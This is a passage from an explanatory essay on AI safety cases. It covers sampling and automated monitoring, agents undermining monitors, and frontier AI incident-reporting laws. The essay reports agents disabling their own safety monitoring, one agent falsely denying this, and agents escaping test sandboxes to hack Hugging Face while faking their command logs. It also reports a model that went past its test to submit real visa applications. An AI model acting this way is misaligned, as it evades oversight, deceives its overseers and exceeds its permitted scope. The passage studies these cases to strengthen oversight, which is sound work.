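The update cycle depends on noticing failures, and rare failures are easy to miss even when nobody is hiding them. Suppose people have a million sessions with a model in a month, and it fails badly in one of every 10,000, or 100 sessions in total. If staff review a random 1% of the sessions, they will find one failure on average. But each failure has a 99% chance of falling outside the sample, so even a careful team would have no failures to report in about 37% of months (0.99¹⁰⁰).

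To have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, staff would need to review about 3% of sessions, or 30,000. Even that would tell them little about the failure rate. Suppose the safety case assumes one failure per 10,000 sessions, and the team raises an alarm when it finds three or more in its 1% sample. If the assumption is right, the team will get a false alarm in about 8% of months. If the failure rate doubles, the team will have a 68% chance of missing the change in any one month. It would almost certainly notice a tenfold rise. A small sample can therefore detect a very large rise in the failure rate, but it is poor at detecting a gradual one.

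Software can check every session. Suppose an automated monitor catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions. It will flag about 10,090 sessions, 90 of them real failures. Staff then read roughly as much as they did with the random sample and find 90 failures instead of one. OpenAI uses a system of this general kind, with several stages. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every fragment of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to more sophisticated automated investigators that use more computing power.

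The monitor's 90% detection rate is now an assumption in the safety case and needs its own indicator. Random sampling is nearly useless for this. The monitor missed ten failures among the some 990,000 sessions it let through, and a 1% sample of those sessions would contain none of the ten about 90% of the time. Staff can instead plant known failures and count how many the monitor flags. This tests the monitor only on kinds of failure that somebody thought of, and the ten it missed may all be of other kinds.

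### When agents weaken the monitor

An agent that interferes with monitoring is a worse problem than a small sample. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that on 20 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring after taking routine instructions as permission. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the agents might merely have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

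For the safety case, the agents' reasons for weakening the monitor matter less than the fact that they could. If agents can do this, a month without alerts may mean that they behaved well or that nothing was watching them. People need another way to tell which it was before they can count the lack of alerts as evidence of safety.

Monitoring can also get worse without any interference. Korbak and colleagues warn that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Tomek Korbak had worked at OpenAI on why this happened in models of Astra's class. He and his colleagues do not think the industry knows how to develop models safely without being able to monitor them, and they want companies to avoid changes that make the problem worse. An unchanged monitor may therefore miss more on this year's model than it did on last year's.

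A safety case that relies on monitoring should include an argument that the monitoring works, with claims and indicators, as in the rest of the case. The events of 2026 suggest at least four such claims.

| Claim about monitoring | Reason for doubt | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|
| It covers every activity in the safety case. | OpenAI ran no reasoning monitors on the July hacking tests. | Share of agent activity with a working monitor |
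| Agents cannot weaken it. | Agents did so in both cases that OpenAI disclosed in October. | Changes to its settings that no person approved |
| It can still spot trouble in new models. | Korbak and colleagues say that models are getting harder to monitor. | Share of planted failures that it flags, measured again for each model |
| People act on its alerts in time. | On 20 September, stopping the work took two and a half hours. | Time from alert to stop |

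The thresholds for the first two indicators are easy to set, at 100% and zero. These indicators have to run somewhere agents cannot reach, or an agent could falsify them as well.

Each extra check on a monitor can be much simpler than the one before, so the chain of monitors watching other monitors doesn't have to be endless. For example, a monitor may have the difficult job of judging whether a long piece of reasoning hides a plan to cheat. To confirm that this monitor is switched on, an ordinary program with no AI in it can check for a signal once a minute and raise the alarm when the signal stops.

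People outside the company can check the rest. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that will assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols provide for on-site work, discussions with employees, publication and a way to settle disputes. METR managed to interview only one employee when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, so talking to staff could make a real difference. An employee may know, for example, that a team has been running its tests with the monitor off, which would be hard for assessors to learn from the monitor's records.

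### The price of keeping up

A living safety case gives people a lot to read. At five minutes each, the 10,090 flagged sessions would take about 840 hours to review, or roughly a month of full-time work for five people. Fewer than one in a hundred of the sessions is a real failure, so reviewers will get used to finding nothing. OpenAI has automated investigators do much of this work, which saves people's time. But part of the safety case then depends on software's judgement of other software, and someone has to check that judgement too.

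Automatic updating has a different weakness, which is that software can compare a test result with a threshold but will not detect that the test is out of date. In Lee and colleagues' design, the builder updates the safety case with each round of tests. Suppose the shop's supplier changes the model, and software repeats the testers' old 2,000 attempts. Six succeed, as before, and every indicator is within its threshold. But the testers devised those attempts against the old model, and the new one may be vulnerable to wordings they never tried.

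A sensible compromise is to let software take permissions away and have people give them back. OpenAI's software now removes permissions when a research model reaches the internet. After the July break-in, OpenAI paused frontier models' research work that could run code or use tools with possible internet access. It then restored the work in a way similar to having people give permissions back, reviewing each piece to decide what could safely resume and changing some of it first.

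People can also approve updates without exercising judgement. A reviewer who has passed forty nearly identical revisions will probably skim the next one, and QinetiQ's representatives approved the Nimrod work without reading any of the reports. Frequent updates could easily produce more of the "paper safety" that Feakins and colleagues warn about, with staff changing little more than the date and version number. A company could keep full reviews for important changes and, for small ones, ask for a short note on why the old evidence still applies. But someone has to decide which changes are small, and the team that wants to release the update is unlikely to be neutral.

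Thresholds come under the same pressure. OpenAI's September incident held up training of its most capable models for eleven days, and the easiest way for any company to avoid a similar delay is to choose a looser threshold. Teams should therefore set thresholds before they see the results. Loosening one later should require the same approval as a new safety case, which would at least leave a record of who asked for the change and why.

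## Laws that ask for safety documents, updates and incident reports

A company that loosens its own safety thresholds may break only its own commitment. The European Union and California now require developers of frontier models to follow some of what they put in writing, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. All three require safety documents and incident reports, but only the European rules require something close to a safety case.

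### Three sets of duties

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk", which in practice are the most capable ones. These developers must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it obeys the Act. Signatories write a framework for all their models and a "Model Report" on each one. According to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, they must give the Model Report to the Commission's AI Office before putting the model on the market.

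California's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. These developers must publish a framework and follow it. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results, either in a transparency report or in a system card.

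New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments aligned the act with California's law and let the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules. The final version omits the third-party audits included in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

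| | EU Act and Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Framework, and a Model Report for each model | Published framework, and a transparency report for each release | Published framework and transparency reports |
| Updates | Model Report: when events undermine its reasoning, and generally every six months for a company's most capable models | Framework: yearly review, with important changes published within 30 days | Modelled on California's |
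| Monitoring after release | Required, to check whether the risk is still acceptable | No separate duty, but the framework must explain how the developer identifies incidents | Modelled on California's |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |

The European deadlines are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that companies must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, highlights the New York act's 72-hour deadline as a difference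 from California's act.

These deadlines start only once a company knows something has happened. California's runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. New York's started when the company determined that a critical incident had occurred, according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), which was written before the amendments. A 72-hour deadline would not have made Anthropic notice its models' break-ins any sooner.

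### Procedures or an argument

If the online shop's chatbot came under California's SB 53, the shop would have to publish how it tests chatbots and a summary of the results, but it would not have to explain why those results were good enough. The act requires a developer to describe how it reviews "adequacy of mitigations" when deciding on a release, but not to show that its safeguards are adequate. The same is true of the documents New York requires.

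The Code goes further by requiring a Model Report to justify why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and to list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. In a safety case, these would be called the top-level claim, the argument and the validity conditions. If one of the listed conditions occurs, the company has reason to update the report. The Code's framework is closer to California's. The Code describes its framework as a "high-level description of implemented and planned processes and measures" (quoted in METR, 2025).

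The public sees little of the safety argument that companies give the EU's AI Office. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that companies need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only when this is necessary to reduce risks. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the argument before the model goes on sale, and the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. In California, the public can read companies' safety documents, but these may not contain an argument.

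### Models that never reach the market

Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's reporting duty applies to models on the market, so it did not clearly cover the prototype, which did most of the damage. The duty may have covered the rest of the attack, since some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

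Even for a model on the market, it is unclear which incidents count as serious. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems and fits models badly. A break-in that causes no physical damage could fall outside that definition. To address this, the Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". The agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own research systems may fit that wording better than the attack on Hugging Face does. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* notes that the Commission's separate draft guidance on serious incidents covers only high-risk AI systems, which come under a different article.

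SB 53 handles unreleased models better. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a prototype can count as one. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

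These duties might not have made OpenAI monitor its July hacking tests. A developer has to follow its own framework, but OpenAI's did not clearly require monitoring for the prototype. Also, if a company never assesses the risk of a particular test, it has no assessment to summarise.

California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" only if one of these things happens:

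- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The act defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in certain ways.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
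- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

Thieves could therefore steal a frontier model without the developer having to report it under SB 53, as long as nobody got hurt.

Only the last item on the list could plausibly cover the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents had faked records of their commands, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the attack qualified, OpenAI had to report it by 4 August, 15 days after discovering its own part in the attack. It had already told the public on 21 July.

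A report in May, when OpenAI's staff saw agents on the internet, would have been more useful, but California's act probably did not require one because nobody had been hurt. The FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal bill, might require a report in such a case. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a non-lawyer's commentary on the forum LessWrong, explains that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm. Its writer thinks any escape from a sandbox would count as loss of control, which companies would have to report within 72 hours. If so, OpenAI's staff would have had a legal reason to tell people higher up in the company about the May sighting. But the writer also thinks that networked test environments always leak, so an agency could receive many reports of minor escapes.

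Developers sometimes report more than they have to. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. Between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Nobody was hurt, so SB 53 would almost certainly not have required a report, but Anthropic told the government anyway.

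The White House's AI task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing a disclosure process. Three federal agencies then published practices for handling incidents during training, but these are voluntary.

### Proposals from Westminster and Carnegie

Britain, where safety cases began, has no law on frontier AI safety. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask what reporting requirements covered incidents like the one at Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 18 November another Commons committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published a much longer list of concerns in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

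The committee identifies ten gaps and makes recommendations on each. Two are the lack of "safety-proof evidence before release" and the lack of mandatory incident reporting. Others concern independent checks on companies' safety claims, controls on training and internal use, and a power to stop a model's deployment. AISI tests models by agreement with their developers. The committee points out that this arrangement does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

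The committee also thinks Britain may need a law that requires AI developers to prevent harm. Such a law would resemble the goal-setting rules under which older British industries write safety cases. The committee wants ministers, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. California's act and the EU Code leave much of that decision to the developers. Google DeepMind had said that society should decide where severe harm begins, and a British law could define that threshold.

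*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, defends California's lighter approach. It argues that governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early, but leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better laws later. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the companies' claims.

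Checking is the weak part of SB 53. The act requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it does not require an outside audit or give the state a specific power to inspect a model. Singer and colleagues accept that California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Some of the people who worked on the study have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports.

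### Should safety documents be compulsory?

A legal duty lets outsiders hold a company to its commitments. California's attorney general can sue a large developer that publishes no framework, breaks the one it published, misleads people about it or fails to report an incident. Without such a duty, a company can quietly drop a promise when it becomes expensive. A duty also makes candor less of a disadvantage, because large rivals have to publish documents too. Reporting an incident need not mean admitting fault, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not regard a serious incident report as an admission of wrongdoing.

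The main objection is that people who have to produce a document may write whatever will pass, as happened with the Nimrod. California's penalty for companies that break their own frameworks could make this worse, because a company can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less. Ortega saw the same problem in his own plan for compulsory reporting. The penalty is also small, at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that counts as a large developer.

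The usefulness of these documents depends heavily on who reads them. The offshore safety regimes that Wilkinson defended have a regulator whose job is to challenge each safety case, but California's act creates no such job. A regulator also needs enough staff and clearly defined terms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an American proposal for compulsory government evaluation before release. Under the proposal, evaluators could not block a model, and if they missed their deadline, the developer could release it anyway. The proposal leaves "severe risk" undefined. The institute warns that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, nobody has settled which incidents companies must report.

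Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. The tests would give officials evidence not written by the developer, but they would not have covered OpenAI's prototype, which was never going to be released.

The case for legally requiring incident reports is stronger than the case for requiring safety arguments. A skilled writer can make an unsafe model sound safe, but would find it harder to explain away an incident such as 20 visa applications on a government website. Among the documentation requirements, the Code's list of conditions for updating a report looks the most useful to enforce. A regulator may struggle to judge whether a long argument about a model is sound, but can more easily check whether a listed condition has occurred and whether the company updated its report.

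### What enforcement has shown

Enforcement has hardly begun, so there is little evidence about whether these duties make anyone safer. According to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), the AI Office's enforcement starts in August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones. New York's act is not yet in force. California's has applied since January 2026, but only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

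Some of the legal pressure on OpenAI over Hugging Face has come from states with no part in these laws. Alabama, for example, subpoenaed the company weeks after 15 states told it to preserve its documents, The Next Web reported. A subpoena can obtain internal messages that a company would never put in a framework, but it is issued after the harm has occurred.

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report each year to the legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed. It will anonymise and combine the information, so the reports may show how many incidents developers reported without revealing whether the Hugging Face break-in was one of them.
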